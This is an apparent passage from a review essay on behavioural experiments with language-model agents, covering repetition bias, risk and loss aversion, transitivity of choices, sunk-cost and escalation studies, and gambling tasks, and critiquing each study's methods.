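Abels and colleagues fitted the model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared costs and resources. Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. Most agents also had instructions about what to care about. The full model predicted choices in unseen scenarios better than a version that took the instructed preferences as given and fitted only the behavioural parameters, and better than one that fitted the preferences but assumed near-perfect planning and choice. When they applied parameters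 from one game to another without refitting, the predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming that the agent pursued its instructions optimally.

This is good evidence for the model as a whole but weak evidence for the repetition bonus, b, because none of the comparisons removes b alone and Abels and colleagues report no fitted values for it. Leaving a motive out of the formula could also inflate b. For example, if an agent contributed five tokens every round because it liked even splits, and the formula did not include that preference, the fit might attribute the pattern to repetition.

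Accurate prediction also doesn't establish how an agent makes its choices. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this on artificial choices generated by known rules. In one condition, the rule used only past rewards and had no tendency to repeat earlier choices. A fine-tuned Llama model predicted these choices almost as well as the true rule, with an average error of 0.39 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 for the rule. Xie then replaced each participant's rewards with someone else's. The true rule's error rose by 2.07, but the Llama model's rose by only 0.19. The Llama model could evidently predict much of the behaviour from the earlier choices, which already reflected the rewards. Similarly, a formula with a repetition bonus could predict an agent well even if the agent was responding to rewards.

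Other studies suggest that some agents repeat their previous choices far more than people do. In a two-stage game in *mini-psych-agent* (2026), a GPT model that kept its full history repeated its first choice from the previous round 95.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for models fitted to human play. If the two options were equally good, b would have to be about 3.1 to produce the 95.8% rate by itself.

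Models differ in how persistent they are. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players fill a net with one kind of sea animal and may abandon it for another. Because a partly filled net has value, the researchers calculated what switching was worth and measured how much better it had to be before a player switched. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, while other models ranged from extremely low to extremely high persistence. GPT-5 was more persistent than people and filled fewer nets, although it chose its new target just as well as they did when it switched.

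Simple copying may explain part of this. Using planted failures, Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that small models tend to repeat a failed command mostly because its text is in the context. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) links agents' attachment to earlier candidates with the inclusion of past results in the prompt.

### When reasoning settles the choice

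When a model reasons before acting, its reasoning becomes part of the text that determines the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied how this happens within a single decision in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model, fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. At each step the model saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves.

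They cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, made the model answer at each one, and recorded the probabilities of the four possible moves. They counted a move as fixed once it ranked first and stayed there until the end. In the median decision, this happened 49% of the way through the reasoning. The leading move changed six times on average before then. The probability of the move the model eventually made averaged 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92% in the last quarter.

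In the 753 decisions where Okcu and colleagues could find a sentence in which the model clearly settled on a move, the forced answers had almost always stabilised before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. Reasons that appear late in the text may therefore have had little to do with the choice. However, a choice can be called "fixed" only in hindsight, because even when the eventual move had a probability above 90%, the leading move changed at least once more in about 9% of cases.

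Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the model changed its move because it had corrected a belief. In a smaller set of decisions, they asked it six questions as it reasoned: whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The leading move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases (2.1%). The leading move went from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers were right throughout.

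So corrections about the immediate surroundings explain few of the changes in moves. Other beliefs might explain more. For example, a model that discovers a shorter route has good reason to change its move, but the discovery would not change any of the six answers. The clearest sign of a gap between belief and action comes from only three decisions, in which the model moved towards a wall that it correctly reported when asked.

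Changing the reasoning text had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the reasoning and 13% to 17% to the move that matched the grid. Telling the model to ignore the borrowed reasoning changed its leading move in only 5.8% of cases. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the second-ranked move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if the probability of the move it would otherwise have chosen was still below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability had reached 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the leading move in 9.6% of cases.

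If text from an earlier turn has a similar effect, and the program keeps the agent's old reasoning, a line such as "I need to win back the $40" could still influence bets long after the model wrote it. Abels and colleagues dropped earlier explanations between rounds and passed on only what the next round of the game required, so any repetition in their data came from a record of moves and results.

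## Risk preferences in single choices, with no history

To test whether a past loss changes an agent's bets, an experimenter can add the loss to the transcript and count how often the answer changes. But even with no history, some answers change because of irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. Suppose a model bets in 70% of runs when the bet is listed first and in 40% when it is listed second. If the experimenter happens to list the bet first after losses and second after wins, losing will appear to raise the betting rate by 30 percentage points, even if the model ignores its losses. Studies of single choices show how much such details can change answers.

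### Portfolios and one-letter answers

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies) of options A and B. It ended with "I choose Option", so the model's next token was its choice. None of the models reasoned first. For the seven models with public weights, they read the score of each letter directly. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated the probability of each letter by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

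They interpreted the scores as utilities, which makes sense only if the scores depend on the portfolios and not on how the prompt presents them. They checked this with six tests, each with a maximum mark of 1.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers only with the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | If A and B are the same portfolio, both letters are equally likely | 0.000–0.836 |
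| Dominance | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If the model favours A over B and B over C, it favours A over C | 0.857–1.000 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

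The models' preferences were highly transitive. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, and the other eleven models scored at least 0.957. Choosing at random would score about 0.5, because Buchanan and Foster counted only cases where the first two answers implied the third.

The order of the options mattered much more. When both options were the same portfolio, Qwen 3 14B put almost all its probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. Order also changed some choices between different portfolios. In a test reported in their appendix, they gave the seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs where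 a higher return came with more risk and in 42% of pairs with equal utility under the model's estimated utility function.

The last test in the table concerns the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle about adding options to a menu. It is separate from the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. A score of 0.5 means that the extra portfolio changed the odds between the original two by a factor of three, enough to turn an even choice into 75% against 25%. By the same conversion, Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 means a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 means a factor of about 1.2.

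A model can get a low score without changing its favourite. If it starts with odds of a thousand to one, those odds can shift a long way and the model can still make the same choice. The score also depends on how decisive the model is. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk aversion but different decisiveness, and the score fell from 0.95 for the least decisive copy to 0.50 for the most decisive. Chance variation in the answers further lowers the score for the models they had to sample.

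### How much risk aversion, and in which wording

To measure risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster fitted a simple utility formula to each model's choices:

U = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

The difference between Qwen's β and Ministral's β is large enough to change which of two portfolios is better. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. At Qwen's β, the riskier portfolio is better, with a utility of 8.8 compared with 4.6 for the safer one. At Ministral's β, the safer portfolio is better, because its utility is 3.6 and the riskier one's is 0.1.

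But for some models, rewording the question made just as much difference. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven open-weight models two other versions of the prompt, with the same portfolios. Ministral's β fell to 0.0043 in both, the median of the seven. Llama 3.1 8B's β was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with a reworded sentence, and 0.0002 with a compact list, which made it almost indifferent to risk. Gemma 4 31B's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. A single figure for risk aversion is therefore reasonable for Gemma, but Llama's figure depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

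Reasoning before answering made position bias stronger in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way. Their estimates imply that Llama 3.1 8B would choose the first of two equally good portfolios about 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. Training worked better. Two copies of the same model, trained towards a chosen level of risk aversion and penalised when option order affected their choices, scored above 0.98 on reflexivity.

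### One noisy ranking or several

The transitivity test depends only on which option a model favours. Strong stochastic transitivity also sets a minimum for how often the model must choose that option. If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 70% of the time, the larger of the two figures. If it chooses A over C only 55% of the time, it still favours A and passes the transitivity test, but it violates strong stochastic transitivity.

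The rule follows from a common model of inconsistent choice, in which each option has one fixed score and the chooser adds independent random noise to the scores before comparing them. The further apart two scores are, the more often the higher one wins. A's lead over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, so A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. In this example, A would beat C 78% of the time with the kind of noise that softmax implies, and at least 70% of the time whatever the shape of the noise.

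*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used this rule to test whether one noisy ranking could explain models' inconsistencies. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings.

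For nearly every model and task, the violations were larger than one noisy ranking would produce by chance. They remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately. In these separate analyses, the average shortfall beyond chance ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

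The separate analyses do not fully rule out effects of presentation. The same item in each pair always comes first in these analyses, so a bias towards the first position can itself create violations. That bias should roughly cancel in the combined data, which also contain violations, but those data mix several wordings. Chawla and colleagues also labelled the items with random letters but did not repeat the test with the letters held fixed.

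They propose that a model has several rankings and uses different ones in different runs. Suppose it ranks the options A, B, C in 60% of runs and B, C, A in the rest. It chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C every time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but the combined choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. Three rankings can produce a cycle, as Condorcet showed for voters in the eighteenth century.

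A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted the language models' choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one ranking even though the violations remained, so something other than multiple rankings must have caused them. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the average shortfall was 7.7 percentage points beyond chance. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot separate multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. The evidence against a single ranking with independent noise is therefore stronger than the evidence for multiple rankings.

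A model that gives several rankings doesn't always have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver.

### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies tested Gemma 4 31B. It scored 0.968 on transitivity with portfolios, but violated strong stochastic transitivity in all four of Chawla and colleagues' tasks. These results are compatible, because a model can consistently favour one option in every pair even if the strengths of its preferences don't fit a single scale. Buchanan and Foster's finding that a useless third option changes the odds also suggests that the strength of a preference is less stable than its direction.

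The subject matter may also contribute, since a portfolio described by two numbers is easier to rank than a joke. It cannot be the whole explanation, because questions about city populations have correct answers and still produced violations.

Buchanan and Foster did not test their portfolio choices for strong stochastic transitivity, but the fit of their utility formula offers some indirect evidence. Among the open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in scores on pairs selected for their large and varied differences in return and risk, but only 48% to 71% on randomly selected pairs. The formula may have the wrong form, or these models may have no single utility function for portfolios either.

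The difference between the two tests matters for money pumps. The pump against cyclic preferences works only if an agent's favourites form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. An agent that chooses A over C only 55% of the time still favours A, so that choice rate would not expose it to the pump.

### Tests of the independence axiom

Neither study tested the independence axiom, which the common-ratio money pump targets. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on it in *Sparks of Rationality*, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity, the other axioms from which expected utility follows. To test continuity, they had a model choose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10 as the chance of $30 rose in steps of five percentage points. The model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back. To test completeness, they swapped the order of the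 options and counted a changed answer as a violation, so their overall score partly measures position bias.

Models that reasoned first complied with the axioms more often than models that did not. This is little evidence about independence in particular, because the test was so easy. In Tak and colleagues' example, one option is a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. The prompt also includes an instruction to maximise monetary gain. The first option is better because $30 is more than $20, so choosing the second would be a plain mistake. People with common-ratio preferences would also choose the first, so a right answer does not show that the model obeys the axiom where people violate it.

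Tak and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B choices without a goal, which are more informative. With reasoning switched on, the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning, and it took the gamble almost exactly when the gamble had the higher expected value. An agent that always did this would satisfy independence. It would prefer an 80% chance of $4,000, worth $3,200 on average, to a sure $3,000. It would also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, so the common-ratio pump would have no reversal to exploit. But this is one small model, and the gambles did not include the near-certain prizes that lead people to reverse their preference.

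Even a clear reversal might have another explanation. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that the philosopher Isaac Levi kept independence and explained the Allais paradox, a close relative of the common-ratio pattern, by dropping the assumption that an agent can compare any two options.

### Loss aversion that changes with the wording

The house-money account assumes that losses normally weigh more than gains, by a factor λ. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimated this factor for seven models, using 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier study of people and sampling each choice 256 times. The human benchmark was 2.63. The models' estimates ranged from 0.01 to 4, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.5 and GPT-5 Mini at 4.

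A λ of 0.01 would mean that losing $100 matters a hundredth as much as winning $100. Wang and colleagues treat the two estimates of 0.01 as signs of irregular choices, not of real indifference to losses. Prospect theory also fitted two of the seven models too poorly for their estimates to be very informative.

They then found the numerical probability that each model treated as equivalent to phrases such as "highly likely", and replaced the numbers with those phrases. The models' general appetite for risk mostly stayed the same, but loss aversion and the weighting of probabilities shifted, especially in smaller models. The phrases matched the original numbers only approximately, so slightly different odds may explain part of the shift.

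Wang and colleagues also obtained these estimates with reasoning switched off in the open-weight models and with the other two models told not to calculate expected values. Tak and colleagues found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B when it could reason freely. Experimenters studying the effect of past losses therefore cannot assume that a model starts with humanlike loss aversion.

### What an experiment on history must control

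Experiments on past wins and losses often use fair or nearly fair bets, so that neither option is obviously better. The order in which options are listed is most likely to decide a model's answer when they are this close in value. Experimenters should therefore present each history equally often with the bet first and with the bet second, and report the results for the two orders separately. An average can mislead if a loss brings the options closer in value, because order then has more influence after a loss than after a win. The set of options should also stay the same, since adding one that nobody would choose can still change the relative odds of choosing the others.

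Each history also needs to be tested with several wordings of the question, because more runs of a single wording do not show how much the answer depends on it. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion had a standard error of 0.0004 with the original prompt, but switching to the compact list changed the estimate by 0.0090, more than twenty times as much. Adding a history also changes the wording, so a transcript with losses needs a comparison transcript of similar length and style that contains nothing relevant to the bet.

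Researchers still need to sample repeatedly, using the same temperature for every history. Helzner varied the temperature for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and urn gambles. He detected a change in how closely the choices followed expected utility in two of the four combinations of model and task.

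## Sunk costs described in a scenario

The simplest way to give a model a history of spending is to describe one in the prompt. For example, the model reads that a company has already spent millions on a project that is going badly, and then chooses whether to spend more. In most of these tests, the model itself did not spend the money or make the earlier decisions.

Changing how much the company has spent, with everything else fixed, tests for a sunk-cost effect, while changing who made the earlier decision tests for escalation of commitment. Neither change has had much effect on the choices of the models tested so far, but some prompts that change several things at once have had very large effects.

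### Changing the money

A scenario meant to test for sunk-cost errors can easily fail to do so, as an early attempt shows. *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz, 2024) asked GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 whether a blackjack player who had bought $500 in chips and lost $150 in 20 minutes should stay at the table or switch to another. GPT-4o scored 82%, which is meant to be the share of answers based on statistical reasoning rather than a rule of thumb. But the player can take the remaining chips to any table, and the odds there are much the same, so neither choice indicates that a model gave weight to the lost $150. The prompt did not offer going home as an option, although Llama chose it in one answer. In another, Llama made something like a sunk-cost error, staying at the table because it had "already invested $500 in chips".

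Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran a much cleaner test as part of the PsyAgentBench benchmark. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B read about a project with poor prospects that would be cheaper to abandon. One version included a sentence about an earlier investment, and the other left it out. The sunk-cost effect is the difference in how often the model continued the project between the two versions.

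Training data contains many descriptions of famous psychology experiments, so a model might give a humanlike answer because it recognises the experiment. To check for this, Bose either named the experiment in the prompt or presented the task as routine, and used either the textbook story or an invented one with the same structure. Some prompts also described the model as agreeable or disagreeable, making twelve combinations.

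The sunk-cost effect was exactly zero in nine of the twelve. In the other three it was at most 1.9 percentage points, or about three answers in 160, and in two of these, the past investment made the model slightly less likely to continue. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 percentage points.

The same model, gpt-oss-120B, behaved very differently in a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which the other participants all give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. With no personality description in the prompt, the model never followed them when the task looked routine. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed them 83.3% of the time in the textbook version and 39.2% in the invented one. It stated the correct answer before going along with the group. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

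Naming the experiment in the prompt led gpt-oss-120B to reproduce at least one famous result, but not the sunk-cost result. One possible reason is that "sunk cost" usually appears next to the word "fallacy", so the name may act as a warning. That would not explain the zeros when the prompt did not name the experiment.

A bigger limitation is that the stories made abandoning the project so clearly the better choice that an effect of past investment could go unnoticed. Suppose the model chooses by the softmax rule at temperature 1, and abandoning scores 8 points more than continuing. The model then continues in 0.03% of runs. If the past investment adds 2 points to the score for continuing, the rate rises to only 0.25%, and the model would probably not continue in any of 160 runs. If the two options had equal scores to begin with, the same 2 points would raise the rate from 50% to 88%.

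Bose's result still differs from how people responded, since most of Arkes and Blumer's respondents wanted to finish their plane even though a rival already had a better one. But it doesn't show whether past spending could change a close decision, and it comes from one model and only two basic scenarios, the textbook one and the invented one.

### Changing who made the decision

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including escalation of commitment. Each model read about a past decision and evidence against it, then rated on a scale from 0% to 100% its intention to change the decision. One version of the scenario attributed the decision to the model, and the other attributed it to someone else.

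GPT-4o scored 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that was 50% inclined to change someone else's decision and 44% inclined to change its own would get the same score. The formula divides the difference by the larger answer, so a small difference between two low answers can produce a high score. Answers of 10% and 0% give the maximum score of 1, while answers of 100% and 90% give only 0.1. These models are several generations old, and they only read in the story that they had made the decision.

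In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had the model make the first decision itself. They ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini across four studies. The first adapted Staw's 1976 experiment. Playing a financial executive, o4-mini gave $10 million in research funds to one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. In a comparison version, a predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that received the original investment, averaged over 500 trials in each case.

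| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The division's past results made by far the largest difference to how much money it received, which is reasonable because a division's record is evidence about its future. o4-mini gave a failing division $530,000 less when it had chosen the division itself than when a predecessor had. This is the reverse of escalation, in which people give more to a failing division because they chose it, as Staw's students did.

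The gap is statistically clear but small, and responsibility may not be the cause. In the prompt, the responsible executive's job depended on sound judgement, while the executive who inherited the investment faced no such threat and had the job because management was unhappy with the previous leadership. o4-mini also chose the first division itself in one version, while the division was chosen at random in the other, so the two groups may contain different mixes of divisions. The experiment cannot measure a sunk-cost effect, because the company had spent the same $10 million in every version.

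Barkett and colleagues also gave o4-mini the role of an adviser. In this scenario, a vice-president had made the first investment alone. The vice-president now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to put the new money into the other one. The researchers report that the model supported escalation in 26% of 2,000 trials, but this figure combines support for reinvesting with support for switching divisions.

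| Results so far | Support when the plan was to reinvest | Support when the plan was to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |

Only reinvesting after bad results counts as escalation, and o4-mini supported that plan in none of 500 trials. Of the 520 cases behind the 26% figure, 492 were plans to switch. The rest of the table seems more likely to reflect an error in scoring the answers than the model's actual advice. It shows that the model readily supported moving money out of a successful division but rarely out of a failing one, which would be very strange advice.

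### Peers and personal stakes

Escalation appears strong in the other two studies by Barkett and colleagues. In every trial of one study, two agents were responsible for an investment that had done badly, and they exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when they were peers, and in 46.2% when one was a vice-president with the final say and the other an assistant.

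Peers may tend to agree with whatever one of them suggests first. The experiment had no comparison group of peers who divided the money without having made an earlier investment, so it can't show whether that investment matters. The published averages are also inconsistent. The average share going to the consumer products division is 0.462 under the hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, the same numbers as the escalation rates. With 249 and 251 trials in the two groups, the overall average should be 0.728, but the paper gives 0.487. The 99.2% figure needs checking against the raw data before anyone relies on it.

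In the last study, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed one division for over twenty years. That division was now in decline, and a competing division was gaining momentum. The vice-president's stock options depended on the declining division, and their job and reputation were at risk. They were also getting divorced and paying for a child's college education. Over 2,000 trials, o4-mini gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

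Much of what this prompt adds concerns the future, so it does not isolate sunk cost. Someone who joined the company last month with the same stock options would also gain from funding the division. Funding it may be bad for the company, but a selfish executive could choose it without giving any weight to the past. The prompt also included an instruction to decide as a leader confronting sunk costs, which nearly reveals what the experiment tests.

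Barkett and colleagues compared the 68.95% with an even split, but o4-mini's usual behaviour is a better benchmark. In their first study, it gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money. The role clearly changed its choice, but it is unclear which part of the role did so. An experimenter could find out by separately varying whether the vice-president holds the stock options and whether they have backed the division for twenty years or have just arrived. If the long-serving vice-president gave the division more than a newcomer with the same options and the same worries, the difference would be due to their history with the division.

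The answers from the 2,000 trials also vary less than one might expect from so many trials. The published quartiles imply that at least half of the answers were either 64.61% or 83.60%.

### How much depends on the wording

Pagliaro's 2026 *Bias Strength Index* study measured how much the wording of a test affects its result, covering eleven biases in eight models. According to Bose, the sunk-cost effects were weak or negligible in all eight models, and for most biases the choice of wording created more uncertainty than chance variation between runs did. Many effects were significant in an analysis of individual trials but not in a stricter test based on the different wordings.

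Suppose five wordings of a sunk-cost story change the continuation rate by 20, 15, 10, 0 and −5 percentage points, averaging 8. Each wording has 400 runs with the past investment and 400 without it, and the rates are all near 50%. The average is about five standard errors above zero if every run counts as a separate observation, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But it is only 1.7 standard errors above zero if each wording counts once, which is not significant with five wordings. The stricter test is the relevant one for predicting the effect of a sixth wording.

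*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused the tests by Malberg and colleagues on three models and found average shifts of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points for biases of judgement. That category combines sunk cost with anchoring and several other biases, so the averages could be the same with or without a sunk-cost effect. Prompts meant to counter these biases slightly lowered the models' accuracy.

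### Whether honouring a sunk cost is always an error

All these experiments treat continuing because of past spending as a mistake. Separability implies that it is, but some philosophers disagree. *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody, 2020) gives the example of someone who has bought a $100 opera ticket and now feels like staying at home. They would do so without hesitation if they had found the ticket in the street, but they feel they should go because they paid for it.

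Nozick defends this tendency by arguing that it can be useful. People who hate wasting money can buy an expensive gym membership to make themselves exercise. In effect, they are sophisticated choosers who use the tendency to bind their later selves. *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Story, 2022) adds that it can also help convince others that a person will follow through. Doody notes, however, that using the tendency in this way could be sensible even if the tendency itself is irrational. This strategy would also be useless to an agent that ignored past payments as completely as gpt-oss-120B did in Bose's test.

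Thomas Kelly argues differently in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that finishing a project can give value to what people have already given up for it, because later events partly determine whether an earlier sacrifice achieved anything. In one of his examples, which Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes, a person prefers that other people's sacrifices not be in vain, which seems reasonable. But Brian Weatherson objects in *Sunk Costs* (2004) that Kelly needs a theory of which past acts deserve to be honoured. Without one, the argument might justify finishing almost anything.

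Doody starts by noting that people feel pressure to honor past spending in some cases and not in others. Someone who rents a raincoat for a camping trip doesn't feel obliged to wear it in the sunshine. If a cashier accidentally gives a customer an opera ticket instead of a $100 note, the customer has lost $100 but feels no pressure to see the opera.

Doody's explanation is that people want to hide "diachronic misfortune", which means ending up with something worse than they could have had by choosing differently. Going to the opera lets the ticket-holder look like someone who wanted to go all along, whereas no one would believe that of a person wearing a raincoat in the sun. People depend on others seeing them as good teammates, so Doody thinks it is reasonable to care about hiding this misfortune and sometimes to honour a sunk cost to do so.

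One might object that a good reputation is a future benefit, so the ticket-holder isn't acting on the past. Similarly, Doody says in another paper that people choose what is best given everything they care about now, including the story of their lives, and that this can look like a separate rule about consistency over time. On that reading, Doody's view is easier to reconcile with separability than its title suggests. The vice-president in Barkett and colleagues' last study also becomes harder to judge, because abandoning the division would damage the vice-president's reputation. Protecting that reputation might be reasonable for the vice-president but still a poor use of the company's $50 million.

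Persistence may also make sense when an agent can't rank its options. In a paper summarised by the business school IESE, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie argue that people with incomplete preferences stick to earlier choices partly to keep their behaviour consistent. Suppose a company can't decide whether project B is better or worse than project A, even if A comes with a $10,000 grant. It might swap A and the grant for B, and later swap B for A without the grant, leaving it $10,000 worse off. Sticking with its first choice would prevent this. But this reason applies only if neither project is clearly better, so it would not justify continuing in Bose's stories.

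### When past spending is evidence

Even someone who accepts separability should take past spending into account when it carries information. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that earlier costs reflect earlier estimates of a project's value. The people who made those estimates may have known things the current decision-maker does not. An agent could easily lack such knowledge if software has cut the older part of its transcript, leaving a record of the payments but not the reasons for them.

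Suppose an agent takes over a project that it would otherwise consider equally likely to be good or bad. Reviewers, who fund 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, have already funded this one, which raises the probability that it is good to 80%. The agent then reads a disappointing progress report, which is three times as likely for a bad project as for a good one, and the probability falls to 57%. If the agent had not known about the funding, the report would have lowered the probability from 50% to 25%. The past payment could therefore reasonably change the agent's decision, but only because it is evidence of what the reviewers thought. If the agent could read everything the reviewers knew and how they weighed it, the payment would provide no further evidence about whether the project is good.

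The same reasoning might explain why o4-mini gave a predecessor's failing choice slightly more than its own. The predecessor could have known something that wasn't in the prompt, whereas o4-mini had already seen the information behind its own choice. The predecessor's choice would be weak evidence, though, because management was unhappy with the predecessor's team.

Changing the amount spent in a story can also change this evidence, since a company that has invested $10 million presumably had more confidence in the project than one that has invested $1 million. Doody's cashier example suggests a way to separate the amount from the evidence. One version of the story could say that the company chose to spend the money on the project, and another that it lost the same sum on the project through a billing error, which isn't evidence of what anyone thought of the project. If the lost money still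 made a model more likely to continue in the billing-error version, the model could not be treating the loss as a sign of someone's earlier judgement.

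## Gambling tasks in which the model's own wins and losses accumulate

Most of the sunk-cost scenarios describe money someone else has spent. In a gambling task, the model places the bets itself, and its wins and losses build up in the transcript. Researchers can see whether it raises its stakes after losing and when it stops.

In most of these experiments, the model's balance changes along with its history of wins and losses, so a model that bets differently after a loss may only be responding to having less money.

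### A slot machine with fixed or free stakes

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine. Each game began with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake if it won, so a $10 bet gained $20 or lost $10, for an average loss of $1. Before each round, the model read its balance and earlier results, then chose to bet or stop. The game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money.

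In half the games, every bet was $10. In the other half, the model could bet any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100 that its balance covered. Lee and colleagues also varied which of five additions the prompt included: an instruction to set a target balance, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint that there might be a hidden pattern, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with each of the 32 combinations under each betting rule, for a total of 1,600 games with fixed bets and 1,600 with variable bets.

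| Model | Bankrupt with fixed stakes | Bankrupt with free stakes | Average free stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

The bankruptcy figures for fixed stakes could hardly have been high, because a player with $100 who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to go bankrupt, and the models stopped after an average of 2 to 9 rounds. With free stakes, a model can lose everything on its first bet. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 320 of its 769 bankrupt games, which can't involve loss chasing because the model had no earlier losses.

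### Measuring loss chasing

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing by the share of its balance that a model bets:

loss chasing = average of max(0, (r′ − r)/r)

Here r is the share the model bet in a round it lost, and r′ is the share it bet in the next round. The average covers every losing round after which the model bet again. If the share falls, the round counts as zero.

One sample prompt, for example, contains a short game in which the model won its first bet, bringing its balance to $120, and then lost four times.

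| Round | Balance before the bet | Bet | Share of balance | Loss-chasing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $120 | $15 | 12.5% | – |
| 3 | $105 | $20 | 19.0% | 52% |
| 4 | $85 | $15 | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | $70 | $15 | 21.4% | 21% |

The average score is about 25%. In round 3 the model bet more after a loss. In round 5 it bet the same $15 as in round 4, but the score is still 21% because its balance had fallen.

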